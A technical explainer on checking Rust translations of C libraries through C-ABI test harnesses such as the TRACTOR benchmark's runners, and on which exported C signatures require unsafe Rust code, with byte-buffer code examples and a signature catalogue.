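# Testing Rust translations of C libraries through the C interface, and the unsafe code this requires

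## What is a C-ABI test harness, and how does it test a Rust translation?

C-to-Rust translation converts software from C into Rust, a newer programming language whose compiler rejects code that could misuse memory unless the programmer explicitly takes responsibility for it. In C, the programmer is always responsible for keeping every access inside its array and for not using memory after releasing it. Memory errors cause roughly 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Windows, according to *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026). Rewriting old C code by hand is expensive, so several groups are building tools that translate it automatically, many of which use large language models. Six teams have been working on such tools since June 2025 under *TRACTOR* (Translating All C to Rust), a programme run by DARPA,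 the US Defense Department's research agency, where Wallach is a programme manager. TRACTOR aims for Rust of the quality and style that a skilled developer would produce.

A Rust translation of a C library has to behave as the C code did. The usual way to check this is with a C-ABI test harness, a program that loads the compiled library and calls its functions by their original C names and signatures (the types of their parameters and results). The harness works on any library that follows the C ABI, the binary convention by which compiled code calls C functions, and Rust can produce such a library. However, C signatures often contain pointers whose validity the Rust compiler cannot check, and Rust allows a program to read or write through them only in code marked as unsafe.

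### A byte buffer in C

Consider a C library that collects bytes in a buffer which grows as needed. Its header, the file that declares the library's types and functions for other C programs, contains one struct and three functions:

```c
typedef struct {
    uint8_t *data;   /* address of the bytes */
    size_t   len;    /* bytes in use */
    size_t   cap;    /* bytes allocated */
} bytebuf;

int      bytebuf_append(bytebuf *b, const uint8_t *src, size_t n);
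uint8_t *bytebuf_take(bytebuf *b, size_t *out_len);  /* caller must free() */
int      bytebuf_clamp(int value, int lo, int hi);
```

`bytebuf_append` copies `n` bytes from the address `src` to the end of the buffer. It enlarges the buffer with C's `realloc` when there is no room, and returns 0 on success or −1 if the system has no memory left. `bytebuf_take` hands the collected bytes to the caller, writes their number to `out_len` and leaves the buffer empty. The caller must later release the bytes with `free()`. `bytebuf_clamp` takes plain integers and returns `lo` if `value` is below `lo`, `hi` if `value` is above `hi`, and otherwise `value` itself. Because the struct is public, a C program may also read `len` or the bytes at `data` without calling any function.

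A C compiler can turn this code into a shared library, a file of machine code (`.so` on Linux) that other programs load when they run. The file contains a table of symbols, each pairing a name with the address of a function or variable. A program that needs `bytebuf_append` looks up that symbol and jumps to its address.

The C ABI defines what the caller and the function must agree on for a call to work. It covers symbol names, how arguments are passed and how types are laid out in memory. On 64-bit Linux machines, for example, the three integer arguments of `bytebuf_clamp` go into three specific processor registers, and a `bytebuf` takes up 24 bytes, with the address first, the length at byte 8 and the capacity at byte 16. A caller that assumed a different order could read the length as an address.

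Function names also need care, because C macros can rename a function before compilation. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) describes such a case from ACTOR, a system in which a language model agent translates whole projects. In the source code of SPHINCS+, a cryptographic library, a function is named `crypto_sign_keypair`, but its symbol in the compiled file is `SPX_crypto_sign_keypair`. The agent exported the source name, so callers would not have found the function. Schesch and Ernst added a warning about such macros to the agent's instructions.

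### The same library in Rust

The language features through which Rust and C code call each other make up Rust's foreign function interface (FFI). Rust's *Foreign Function Interface* guide explains how to make a Rust function callable from C. The developer marks the function `extern "C"`, so that it follows the C calling convention, and adds the attribute `no_mangle`, which keeps the compiler from replacing the function's name with a generated one. A setting named `cdylib` makes the compiler produce a shared library for C callers. Structs that cross the boundary need the attribute `#[repr(C)]`, since Rust otherwise gives no guarantee that their layout matches C's. With these additions the clamp function looks as follows (`c_int` is Rust's name for C's `int`):

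```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub extern "C" fn bytebuf_clamp(value: c_int, lo: c_int, hi: c_int) -> c_int {
    if value < lo { lo } else if value > hi { hi } else { value }
}
```

The attribute is marked `unsafe` because symbol names could clash. The body of the function is ordinary Rust, and a C program can call the function without being changed.

A Rust developer who wrote the library afresh would hardly choose the C interface for the buffer itself. A more natural version is:

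```rust
#[derive(Default)]
pub struct ByteBuf {
    bytes: Vec<u8>,
}

impl ByteBuf {
    pub fn append(&mut self, src: &[u8]) {
        self.bytes.extend_from_slice(src);
    }
    pub fn take(&mut self) -> Vec<u8> {
        std::mem::take(&mut self.bytes)
    }
}

pub fn clamp(value: i32, lo: i32, hi: i32) -> i32 {
    if value < lo { lo } else if value > hi { hi } else { value }
}
```

`Vec<u8>` is Rust's growable array of bytes. Like the C struct, it holds an address, a length and a capacity, but it keeps them private and releases its memory automatically once nothing owns it. The parameter `&[u8]` is a slice, a reference to a run of bytes that carries its own length, so a caller cannot pass the wrong length. `take` returns a `Vec<u8>`, so the caller does not need to call `free()`. `append` has no error code because a `Vec` by default ends the program when memory runs out. This code is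 idiomatic Rust, meaning that it uses Rust's own types and conventions instead of C's.

### Raw pointers, unsafe code and soundness

A C program cannot pass a Rust slice. It passes an address and, separately, a number, and the Rust function that receives them needs a signature to match:

```rust
#[repr(C)]
pub struct CByteBuf {
    data: *mut u8,
    len: usize,
    cap: usize,
}

pub unsafe extern "C" fn bytebuf_append(
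    b: *mut CByteBuf, src: *const u8, n: usize,
) -> c_int
```

The types that begin with `*mut` and `*const` are raw pointers, Rust's equivalent of C pointers. For Rust's ordinary references (`&`), the compiler guarantees that the memory exists for as long as the reference does and that nothing changes it unexpectedly in the meantime. The compiler makes no such guarantees for a raw pointer, which may be null, point to freed memory, or point to three bytes when `n` is 300.

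Safe Rust code can hold a raw pointer and pass it around, but reading or writing through the pointer is an unsafe operation. So is calling a function marked `unsafe` or using a mutable global variable (`static mut`). Rust permits these operations only inside a block or function marked `unsafe`. The Rust guide describes an unsafe block as a promise to the compiler that the unsafety does not leak out of the block. If the programmer breaks this promise, the result is undefined behaviour, which means the language places no requirements on what the program does next. The program may crash, produce a wrong result, become vulnerable to attack, or show no visible effect.

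Unsafe code can be entirely correct, and the term for correctness of this sort is soundness. An interface is sound if no caller in safe Rust can use it to cause undefined behaviour. A small function makes the distinction clear:

```rust
pub fn first_byte(p: *const u8) -> u8 {
    unsafe { *p }
}
```

The function compiles, but it is unsound. Its signature lacks `unsafe`, so safe code can call it with any address, including an invalid one. Marking the function `unsafe`, as in the signature of `bytebuf_append` above, fixes this by making each caller responsible for passing a valid pointer. The guide also shows the opposite arrangement, in which a safe Rust function accepts a slice and passes its address and length to a C compression library. That function contains an unsafe block but is safe to call with any input, provided the C library behaves as documented.

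Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, a post from one of the programme's participants, states that a program has memory safety and thread safety if it compiles and neither it nor any of its dependencies use `unsafe`. For each unsafe block, a person or a separate tool has to show that the code is safe, because the compiler can't. When a C program calls `bytebuf_append`, safety also depends partly on the C program, which the Rust compiler doesn't check.

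### Why the tests use the C signatures

Equivalence testing gives the original and the translation the same inputs and compares the results. Wallach considers evidence of equivalence harder to obtain than the translation itself, because old codebases often lack good tests, and it is unclear what "equivalent" should mean when the code is the only specification. His examples include a C program that greets the person named on the command line and crashes if the name is missing. C2Rust, a rule-based translator whose output keeps C's structure and is almost entirely unsafe, reproduces the crash. A hand-written Rust version prints the greeting with an empty name. Most users would prefer this, but a strict comparison counts it as a failure. Similarly, Rust's built-in `clamp` stops the program when `lo` is greater than `hi`, whereas the C clamp function returns a number, so a translator that picked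 the obvious Rust equivalent would fail a test with the limits reversed.

The C function signatures are a convenient place to pass in inputs and collect results because both libraries have them. A harness for the byte buffer needs only the path of a `.so` file, so it can load the C or the Rust build without any change to the test. After translating a library, ACTOR's agent writes tests that load the C and Rust versions side by side, call the same functions with the same inputs, and require matching outputs. Alternatively, a tester can run the C library once and store each input with its output as a test vector, then check any number of translations against these vectors later. In both cases, a test that fails on the original C library is faulty.

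The C header also exists before any translation does, so a test in C can be written without knowing the translator's choices. A test in Rust would depend on those choices, such as whether a type is named `ByteBuf` or `Buffer`, and whether `append` returns nothing or a `Result`. For eight C libraries that ship without tests, ranging from 49 to 106,123 lines, the translation system *ENCRUST* (2026) uses small driver programs that feed byte sequences into each library's public functions. AFL++, a fuzzer (a tool that generates inputs automatically in search of new program behaviour), supplied the sequences, and the evaluation kept 1,000 inputs per library.

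Because the header settles the interface, a tester can also hide the tests. The translator learns from the C source which functions it must provide, so it does not need to see the inputs and expected outputs, which it could otherwise hard-code or fit too closely. Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026), in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, give translators the C source and the material needed to build it, but withhold the test vectors. They also hold back some test cases entirely, while participating teams received the public ones six months before the evaluation. Systems that repair their output by running tests therefore need other tests to work with. Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, had to write their own initial test vectors before their system could attempt the benchmark, and then used the official ones to score the results. This protection weakens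 with time because the batteries are now public, and the training data of later language models may include them.

Many owners of C code want a drop-in replacement, which is a library that existing C programs can link against without any change. If the Rust byte buffer passes its tests through the C interface, the tested calls work for such programs too, but the evidence covers only those calls and inputs. A program that reads `cap` directly, or calls a function that no test exercises, may still fail.

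The pass rate can serve as a benchmark score or as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that scored well. *Towards Reliable C-to-Rust Translation with Rule-Guided Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model partly on the share of tests its Rust code passes. The expected outputs were recorded from the original C function, and code that does not compile or passes no tests receives a reward of −1.

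### One library test in TRACTOR, step by step

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which tests and evaluates the translators for DARPA, built the TRACTOR benchmark. As of September 2026, it consists of two batteries of small test cases and three larger milestone projects. The last project is a modified version of libgit2, a library form of the version-control tool Git, with about 100,000 lines of code. Okhravi and colleagues took some cases from real software and wrote others, by hand or with a language model, to exercise particular features of C. They call a translation correct if its observable input and output behaviour matches that of the C program on all test vectors, and they state that this is not a claim of logical equivalence.

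Each test vector is a file in JSON, a common text format for structured data, with these fields:

| Field | Content | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| `argv` | command-line arguments | executables |
| `stdin` | input text for the program | both |
| `env` | environment variables | both |
| `stdout` | expected output | both |
| `stderr` | expected error output | both |
| `rc` | expected return code | executables |
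| `lib_state_in` | state to pass into the library | libraries |
| `lib_state_out` | state to expect back | libraries |
| `has_ub` | description of undefined behaviour | both |

Suppose that the byte buffer were one of the library cases, under the name `bytebuf_lib`. A vector for `bytebuf_append` might then contain the following, where the numbers are the character codes of "hi" and "!":

```json
{
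  "lib_state_in":  { "bytes": [104, 105], "src": [33] },
  "lib_state_out": { "result": 0, "bytes": [104, 105, 33] }
}
```

Each library case has its own runner, a small harness that determines how the entries in the two state fields map onto the library. The benchmark lets these entries be arguments, return values or anything else the runner uses to define equivalence.

Two tools carry out the test. Test Runner, a Python program, finds the C or Rust projects, builds them and the runners, and starts a container (an isolated environment) for the test vectors. Inside the container, it calls Cando, which evaluates one vector at a time.

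Cando first checks `has_ub` and skips the vector if its author has described undefined behaviour there. Otherwise it uses the runner, which specifies a shared library, built from either the C or the Rust code, and the symbol to call in it. For `bytebuf_lib`, the runner would load the `.so` file, look up `bytebuf_append`, set up a `bytebuf` struct whose `data` points to the bytes of "hi", put the "!" into an array, and call the function with the two addresses and the length 1. The runner makes the same call whether the library was built from C or Rust.

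After the call, the runner reads the return value and the contents of the struct, and Cando compares them with `lib_state_out`. Anything the library printed must match `stdout` and `stderr`. A vector may give these two as patterns instead of fixed text, which helps when floating-point results differ in the last digits. The vector passes if `bytebuf_append` returned 0 and the struct holds the three expected bytes.

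Whether a translation passes depends on what the runner's author chose to check. The vector above omits `cap`, so a translation that writes nonsense into that field can still pass, even though it would break a C program that relies on it. If the vector included `cap`, a translation would pass only if it enlarged its memory in exactly the same steps as the C code. Similarly, a runner that compares the bytes returned by `bytebuf_take` but never frees them would not detect that a Rust library had returned memory that C's `free()` cannot release.

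For programs that leave their results in files, Okhravi and colleagues added a second form of test vector. It is a folder containing the JSON file, a setup script, any resources the script needs, and an archive of the files that the program should create, change or delete. Test Runner uses Falco, a security monitor, to record which files change during the run, and compares them with the archive. It runs the same procedure on the C projects whenever someone proposes a change to the test corpus, to catch vectors that misstate the C code's behaviour before they are used to test a translator.

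The `has_ub` field does not fully settle how to treat undefined behaviour. For example, `bytebuf_append(&b, b.data, b.len)` appends a buffer to itself. If the buffer has to grow, `realloc` may move the bytes and release the old memory, leaving `src` pointing to freed memory. The C code may still print the right answer every time on a given machine. Okhravi and colleagues use the compiled program as the reference, so if the C code, built with the clang compiler on the evaluation system, reliably produces some output, the Rust code should produce it too, even if it results from undefined behaviour. This rule currently has no effect on the automated score for known cases, because Cando skips the marked vectors and the evaluators assess them separately, but it does apply to unmarked cases. Schesch and Ernst trace three of ACTOR's failures to undefined behaviour in the C programs, including a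 write past the end of an array, which suggests that some unmarked cases do affect the score.

### Library cases and executable cases

TRACTOR also contains cases that compile to an executable, which a user runs from the command line. For these cases, the harness supplies arguments and input text, and checks the printed output, the return code and, where relevant, the files. These cases share one runner. The translator may rename every function, replace every struct and reorganise the project, as long as the input and output behaviour stays the same. If the byte buffer were part of such a program, the translation could use the safe `ByteBuf` from above and drop the C interface, whereas a library translation must keep the original symbols and signatures.

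Schesch and Ernst measured how much this difference matters to a translator by swapping ACTOR's prompts for libraries and executables. The agent still passed 59 of 61 executable cases with the library prompt, but only 4 of 149 library cases with the executable prompt, because it wrote idiomatic Rust that compiled but exported no symbols for the harness to call. C2SaferRust, another system they tested, rewrites working C2Rust output into safer Rust. In the process, it changes C string pointers in exported functions to slices, and the resulting libraries no longer link against the harness. Both results provide little evidence about whether the translated logic was right, because the harness could not call the functions to test them.

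Farrukh and colleagues found a smaller gap of the same kind. They ran ORBIT, which directs coding agents through a translation function by function, on 13 of the benchmark's hardest cases. It passed four of five executables and five of eight libraries. They attribute the difference to the harness's stricter requirements for ABI compatibility, preserved state and the FFI boundary, since they had designed ORBIT to avoid the FFI and to test with Rust's own tools. In the case `030_int_underflow`, which exists as both an executable and a library, ORBIT passed every test vector for the executable and none for the library, which is consistent with their explanation. With only 13 cases, though, the gap could easily be chance, and Farrukh and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to small differences between C's standard functions and their nearest Rust counterparts. In one library case,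 ORBIT computed a power in 32-bit precision where C uses 64-bit, which would have produced wrong digits through any interface.

Okhravi and colleagues write that preserving a library's symbols and signatures makes the translation harder to optimise and "requires the use of unsafe". They explain that the library functions in the first battery need a C interface for the tests, and that this interface needs unsafe code so that C can call it. Schesch and Ernst also note beside their results that the benchmark inherently requires unsafe code. Okhravi and colleagues accept these drawbacks because a library with the original interface can serve as a drop-in replacement, which they consider important for moving from C to Rust gradually. The owner of a large C system can then replace one library at a time without changing the programs around it. The benchmark still counts the unsafe operations in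 each translation, including those that its own interface requires.

Whether an exported function needs unsafe operations depends on the types in its signature, so "requires the use of unsafe" is somewhat too strong as a general statement. The exported `bytebuf_clamp` has a C signature and a C harness can call it by name, but the function's body contains no unsafe operation. `bytebuf_append` needs one because it has to read from an address that the caller supplies.

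## Which C function signatures can Rust export without unsafe code?

An exported Rust function can contain unsafe code in its attributes as well as its body. Every export needs an attribute that sets its C name, whatever types its signature contains.

### The export attribute and the unsafe-code lint

Rust normally generates symbol names that keep two functions named `clamp` in different libraries from colliding. The `no_mangle` and `export_name` attributes both remove this protection. `export_name` lets the developer choose the symbol, which would suit the SPHINCS+ function that a C macro renames. With either attribute, a developer could write a function entirely in safe Rust, export it as `malloc`, and so replace C's memory allocator and crash the program.

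Rust's *Unsafe attributes* therefore requires the form `#[unsafe(no_mangle)]` from the 2024 edition onwards (an edition is a version of the language rules that each library selects). The developer promises that no other global function has this name, which the compiler cannot verify on its own. The new form dates from Rust 1.82, according to Ferrous Systems, a company that teaches Rust. Libraries on the 2021 edition or earlier may still write `#[no_mangle]`, so the same export can contain the word `unsafe` in one library and not in another.

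Recent compilers catch some mistakes with names. Releasebot's *Rust Release Notes* (2026) lists new checks in Rust 1.98 for libraries that define core C symbols such as `memset` and `strlen`. Rust 1.99 extended these checks to POSIX symbols, the standard functions of Unix systems. It also made `no_mangle` on a generic function an error, because the compiler produces separate machine code for each type the function handles, and one symbol cannot refer to all of it.

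Writing `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` at the top of a crate (the unit that Rust compiles at once, usually a library or program) turns the `unsafe_code` lint, an optional compiler check, into an error that no part of the crate can switch off. Rust's lint documentation shows that the check covers `no_mangle` and `export_name` as well as unsafe blocks. The compiler therefore rejects even `bytebuf_clamp`, whose body only compares integers, with the error "declaration of a `no_mangle` function". It does so whether the attribute is written `#[unsafe(no_mangle)]` or in the older form, `#[no_mangle]`. JonathanBrouwer's *Move logic for emitting UNSAFE_CODE for unsafe attributes to attr parsing* (2026), a compiler change that took effect in Rust 1.98, extended the lint to all unsafe attributes. Before that, it covered three, including `no_mangle`.

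The weaker setting `deny` lets the developer exempt a module. Rust's *lint unsafe code*, a test in the compiler's source, includes exported functions in such a module. Under `forbid`, the developer has to move the exports into a second crate that calls the first. The first crate then passes the check, but the library as a whole still contains the attribute.

### A catalogue of signatures

The table shows what each kind of C signature requires besides the export attribute. Where possible, the last column gives a Rust declaration that works with the same C header and needs no unsafe operations.

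| C signature | Usual Rust export | Unsafe operation | What the compiler cannot check | Declaration without an unsafe operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers: `int f(int x)` | `x: c_int` | none | the C header declares the same types | the same |
| Pointer to one object: `void f(const T *p)` | `p: *const T` | `*p` | `p` points to a live, initialised `T` | `p: Option<&T>` |
| Pointer with length: `void f(const uint8_t *p, size_t n)` | `p: *const u8, n: usize` | `slice::from_raw_parts(p, n)` | `n` readable bytes start at `p` | only for a fixed length |
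| C string: `void f(const char *s)` | `s: *const c_char` | `CStr::from_ptr(s)` | a zero byte ends the string | does not exist |
| Output parameter: `void f(size_t *out)` | `out: *mut usize` | `out.write(v)` | `out` points to writable memory for a `size_t` | `out: Option<&mut MaybeUninit<usize>>` |
| Opaque handle: `ctx *ctx_new(void)`, `void ctx_free(ctx *c)` | `*mut Ctx` | `Box::from_raw(c)` | `c` came from `ctx_new`, and nobody has freed it | return `Box<Ctx>`, accept `Option<Box<Ctx>>` |
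| Public struct: `struct { uint8_t *data; size_t len; }` | a struct with `#[repr(C)]` | reading through `data` | the layout matches the header, and `data` and `len` agree | depends on the fields |
| Memory the caller must free: `char *f(void)` | `-> *mut c_char` | calling `malloc` and filling the memory | the memory came from the allocator behind the caller's `free()` | does not exist |
| Callback: `void f(void (*cb)(void *), void *ctx)` | `cb: Option<unsafe extern "C" fn(*mut c_void)>, ctx: *mut c_void` | `cb(ctx)` | `cb` has this signature, and `ctx` points to what it expects | drop `unsafe` from the type of `cb` |
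| Variadic function: `int f(int n, ...)` | `n: c_int, mut args: ...` | `args.next_arg::<c_int>()` | another argument exists and has a compatible type | does not exist |
| Global variable: `extern int level;` | `pub static mut level: c_int` | reading or writing `level` | no other thread uses it at the same time | `pub static level: AtomicI32` |

### Plain numbers

A function that takes and returns numbers needs no unsafe operation. Microsoft's *Rust for C/C++ Programmers* exports an `add` function on two 64-bit integers with no unsafe block. However, the Rust compiler never reads the C header, so it can't detect that a parameter is declared as `long` in the header and `c_int` in the Rust code. *Functions and Methods*, a text on Rust's FFI, warns that a mismatch between declaration and definition causes undefined behaviour.

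Rust also has types that are passed from C as integers but allow fewer values. A C function with an `enum` parameter generally accepts any integer. If the Rust export declares an `enum` with three variants and a C program passes 7, the behaviour is undefined, even though the Rust code contains no unsafe block. The export can avoid this by taking a `c_int` and checking the value before converting it to the `enum`.

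Similarly, a `bool` must be 0 or 1. According to the Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.99.1* (2026), the compiler for a time had a bug that could leave seven bits of the result unspecified when a Rust function returned a `bool` to C on x86-64 processors. The caller might then see a number other than 0 or 1, and a harness that compared the raw value could have rejected a correct translation.

### Pointers that Rust can declare as references

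A Rust reference and a C pointer to one object are both plain addresses. A reference cannot be null, but `Option<&T>` can be `None`, and Rust guarantees that `None` has the same representation as a null pointer. Suppose the byte-buffer header also declared `size_t bytebuf_len(const bytebuf *b)`. The export could then be:

```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub extern "C" fn bytebuf_len(b: Option<&CByteBuf>) -> usize {
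    match b {
        Some(buf) => buf.len,
        None => 0,
    }
}
```

The function contains no unsafe operation, and a C program calls it the same way it would call a version that takes a raw pointer. The C caller is now solely responsible for passing a valid address, and has no compiler to check it. ANSSI's *Foreign Function Interface (FFI)*, part of a guide from the French cybersecurity agency, points out that C code may call such functions with any parameter values.

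A reference parameter places more requirements on the C caller than a raw pointer does. An invalid raw pointer does harm only if the function dereferences it, but a reference must be valid as soon as the function starts, even if the function never uses it. During the call, nothing may change an object passed as `&T`, unless its type is designed for shared modification, and nothing else may read or change an object passed as `&mut T`. A correct C program can break these rules, for instance by passing the same object as two arguments.

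Output parameters work in the same way, except that C callers often pass the address of a variable they have not yet initialised, and Rust code may not treat uninitialised memory as a number. The type `MaybeUninit<usize>` represents memory that may or may not hold a value, and writing to it does not require unsafe code.

An opaque handle is a pointer to a struct whose fields the header does not reveal. The C program gets the handle from one function, passes it to others, and releases it with a final call. Rust code would naturally hold such an object in a `Box`, a pointer that frees the object's memory when it goes out of scope. Ferrous Systems' type table lists `Box<T>` as equivalent to a C pointer if `T` has a fixed size. `ctx_new` can therefore return a `Box<Ctx>`, and the functions that use the handle can take `Option<&mut Ctx>`. `ctx_free` can take `Option<Box<Ctx>>` and have an empty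 body, because Rust frees the `Box` when the function returns. A library that exposes only handles and numbers needs no unsafe operations in its exported functions, but a C program still causes undefined behaviour if it frees a handle twice or uses one from two threads at once.

Some code that uses raw pointers as handles creates them with `Box::leak` and later rebuilds the `Box` to free the object. The Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.99.0* (2026) advises against this because it interacts badly with compiler optimisations, and recommends `Box::into_non_null` instead.

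### Raw pointers in functions not marked unsafe

A translator can also avoid the word `unsafe` in a signature by keeping the raw pointer and putting an unsafe block in the body:

```rust
#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub extern "C" fn bytebuf_len(b: *const CByteBuf) -> usize {
    unsafe { (*b).len }
}
```

This version passes the same C tests, since C does not mark functions as unsafe and the machine code is the same with or without the marker. However, an exported function is also an ordinary Rust function, so this one is unsound for the same reason as `first_byte` above. Safe Rust code that imports it can call `bytebuf_len(8 as *const CByteBuf)`.

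Writing `pub unsafe extern "C" fn` fixes this. With `Option<&CByteBuf>`, the function doesn't need the `unsafe` marker because safe Rust code cannot create an invalid reference. All three versions behave the same under a C-ABI harness that passes only valid pointers. Clippy, Rust's standard collection of additional lints, reports public functions of the unsound kind.

### Arrays and strings

`Option<&u8>` does not work for an array, because a reference to one byte does not give access to the next. C passes the array's address and its length `n` separately, and the exported function has to combine them into a slice with `slice::from_raw_parts`. This call is unsafe because nothing in the program records whether `n` bytes exist at that address. The exported function can check for a null pointer, but it cannot detect a wrong length.

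C programs often pass an empty array as a null pointer with length 0, and many C functions accept this. A Rust slice must have a non-null address even if it is empty, so an export that calls `from_raw_parts` without checking for null has undefined behaviour on this harmless input.

Fixed-length arrays are an exception. In C, the parameter `const uint8_t key[32]` is a pointer, and the 32 is only documentation. The Rust export can declare it as `Option<&[u8; 32]>` and read all 32 bytes without an unsafe operation. This is useful for cryptographic libraries, where keys and hashes usually have fixed sizes.

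A C string does not store its length. It ends at the first zero byte, which `CStr::from_ptr` searches for. If that byte is missing, the search runs past the end of the string's memory.

### Public structs and global variables

For a public struct, the developer has to list the right fields in the right order, even with `#[repr(C)]`. Reading and writing number fields is safe. Fields such as `data` and `len` are harder, because `len` gives the length of the memory that `data` points to, and C code can change either field between calls without going through the library.

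The same applies to global variables. Rust's direct equivalent is a `static mut`, and every use of it is unsafe because two threads might access it at once. For an integer, the developer can instead use `AtomicI32`, which Rust code can safely read and write from several threads. It has the same size and alignment as a C `int` on common systems. A C program that assigns to the variable in the ordinary way while Rust code reads it in another thread still causes undefined behaviour. A constant can be a plain `static`, which Rust can read without unsafe code, provided that the C code never writes to it.

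### Memory that the caller must free

Rust does not guarantee that the memory of a `Vec` or a `Box` comes from C's `malloc`, so passing it to `free()` is undefined behaviour. On Linux, Rust's default allocator currently calls `malloc` for ordinary requests, so a harness that frees the returned bytes this way will usually work. The bug may appear only on another system or after the library changes its allocator.

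If the C header tells callers to release memory with `free()`, the Rust library must allocate that memory with C's allocator. According to Rust's *external blocks*, a C function that Rust code declares is unsafe to call unless the declaration marks it `safe`. A developer could justify that marker for `malloc`, which accepts any size, but not for `free` or `realloc`, which require a valid pointer. Even with `malloc` marked `safe`, writing to the new memory is unsafe.

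Since November 2026, developers can also give a `Vec` or a `Box` its own allocator (Rust Blog, *Announcing Rust 1.100.0*, 2026). With an allocator that calls `malloc` and `free`, the rest of the library could use a `Vec` and still hand its memory to a C caller. The unsafe code would then be in the allocator, which the developer has to write only once.

### Callbacks and variadic functions

C libraries often accept a function pointer together with a `void *`, which the library passes back to the function unchanged. A Rust export can pass this pointer on without unsafe code, whatever it points to. Calling the function requires an unsafe block only if its declared type is `unsafe extern "C" fn`. If the type omits `unsafe`, the export is still sound, because safe Rust code can only supply functions that are safe to call with any pointer, although a C caller can supply any function. If a callback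 written in C++ throws an exception that reaches Rust through an `extern "C"` function, the behaviour is undefined, according to the *Functions* chapter of the Rust language reference.

A variadic function, such as C's `printf`, takes any number of additional arguments after its fixed ones. *RFC 2137*, which proposed Rust support for these functions, described them as one of the last gaps in what Rust could export to C. Without that support, a translation had to keep a small piece of C for each variadic function. Rust 1.99, released on 1 October 2026, added the support to the stable language.

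A variadic function reads its arguments one at a time with `next_arg`, which is always unsafe. Rust's *Struct VaList* requires that another argument exists and that its type is compatible with the type being read. For example, two integer types are compatible if they have the same size and both can represent the value. The compiled call does not record how many arguments the caller passed, so the function relies on a count or a format string, either of which can be wrong. C also widens some arguments before the call, such as `short` to `int` and `float` to `double`, so the Rust code must read the wider type.

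### Panics that reach a C caller

Rust code panics on certain errors, such as an out-of-range array index. The program then normally unwinds, leaving one function after another and cleaning up on the way. C callers cannot handle unwinding. Before Rust 1.81, a panic that left an `extern "C"` function was undefined behaviour. Under the current language reference, the program instead aborts at the boundary, and it may or may not run the pending clean-up code first.

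An export therefore needs no unsafe code to guard against panics, but an abort can still break a test. If the C library returned −1 for a bad index and the translation panics instead, the whole process ends, along with any test harness that loaded the library into it. To prevent this, the developer can wrap the body in `catch_unwind`, a safe function that turns a panic into an ordinary value, and return the C library's error code. This works only if the build is set to unwind on panic rather than abort immediately. The `extern "C-unwind"` convention lets the panic continue into the caller, but this is of little use when the caller is plain C.

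### The byte-buffer exports in full

The following code exports the three functions of the byte-buffer library. It assumes the 2024 edition, where the compiler warns by default about unsafe operations outside an unsafe block, even inside functions marked `unsafe`. Each of the seven unsafe operations has its own block and a label.

```rust
use std::ffi::{c_int, c_void};
use std::ptr;

unsafe extern "C" {
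    fn realloc(old: *mut c_void, size: usize) -> *mut c_void;
}

#[repr(C)]
pub struct CByteBuf {
    data: *mut u8,
    len: usize,
    cap: usize,
}

#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn bytebuf_append(
    b: *mut CByteBuf, src: *const u8, n: usize,
) -> c_int {
    let buf = unsafe { &mut *b };                             // U1
    let Some(needed) = buf.len.checked_add(n) else { return -1 };
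    if needed > buf.cap {
        let cap = needed.max(buf.cap.saturating_mul(2));
        let data = unsafe { realloc(buf.data.cast(), cap) };  // U2
        if data.is_null() { return -1; }
        buf.data = data.cast();
        buf.cap = cap;
    }
    let end = unsafe { buf.data.add(buf.len) };               // U3
    unsafe { ptr::copy_nonoverlapping(src, end, n) };         // U4
    buf.len = needed;
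    0
}

#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub unsafe extern "C" fn bytebuf_take(
    b: *mut CByteBuf, out_len: *mut usize,
) -> *mut u8 {
    let old = unsafe { b.read() };                            // U5
    unsafe { out_len.write(old.len) };                        // U6
    let empty = CByteBuf { data: ptr::null_mut(), len: 0, cap: 0 };
    unsafe { b.write(empty) };                                // U7
    old.data
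}

#[unsafe(no_mangle)]
pub extern "C" fn bytebuf_clamp(value: c_int, lo: c_int, hi: c_int) -> c_int {
    if value < lo { lo } else if value > hi { hi } else { value }
}
```

| Label | Operation | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | turn `b` into a reference | `b` points to an initialised `bytebuf` that nothing else uses during the call |
| U2 | call C's `realloc` | `data` is null or came from C's allocator, and nobody has freed it |
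| U3 | compute the address after the last byte | `len` does not exceed the memory at `data` |
| U4 | copy the new bytes | `n` readable bytes start at `src`, they do not overlap the destination, and `cap` is the true size of the memory at `data` |
| U5 | read the struct | `b` points to an initialised `bytebuf` |
| U6 | write the length | `out_len` points to writable memory for a `size_t` |
| U7 | empty the struct | `b` points to writable memory |

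These preconditions apply to the test harness too. A runner that points `data` at a fixed array or a Rust `Vec`'s memory violates U2 as soon as the buffer has to grow. Appending a buffer to itself violates U4 if `realloc` moves the bytes, a flaw the Rust version shares with the C code.

A developer can reduce the number of unsafe operations without changing the C header. For example, `bytebuf_take` needs none if it takes an `Option<&mut CByteBuf>` and an `Option<&mut MaybeUninit<usize>>`. However, a C program might call `bytebuf_take(&b, &b.len)` to store the length in the struct itself. The version above handles this call correctly and leaves the buffer empty. In the version with references, this valid C call would be undefined behaviour, because Rust does not allow two `&mut` arguments to overlap.

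In `bytebuf_append`, a reference parameter would remove U1. U3 could use `wrapping_add`, a safe method that computes the same address, but this would only reduce the number of unsafe operations, since the copy in U4 would still depend on the address being right. The call to `realloc` and the copy from `src` would remain. A custom allocator could move the call elsewhere in the library, but no choice of parameter types removes the copy, because the header allows any length.

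### When the claim holds

Okhravi and colleagues state that a C interface "requires the use of unsafe", which is true of the export attribute. Every function or variable that a C-ABI harness finds by its original name needs this attribute in the Rust source, and a crate that forbids unsafe code cannot contain the attribute. The library needs unsafe operations only if it has to read or write an array of variable length, read a C string, fill memory that the caller will release with `free()`, or read variadic arguments. For the other signatures in the table, a developer can choose Rust types that need no unsafe operations, but the C caller must still meet conditions that no compiler checks. If the Rust signature uses references, these conditions can be stricter than the original library's.

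## How far does the unsafe code spread beyond the exported functions?

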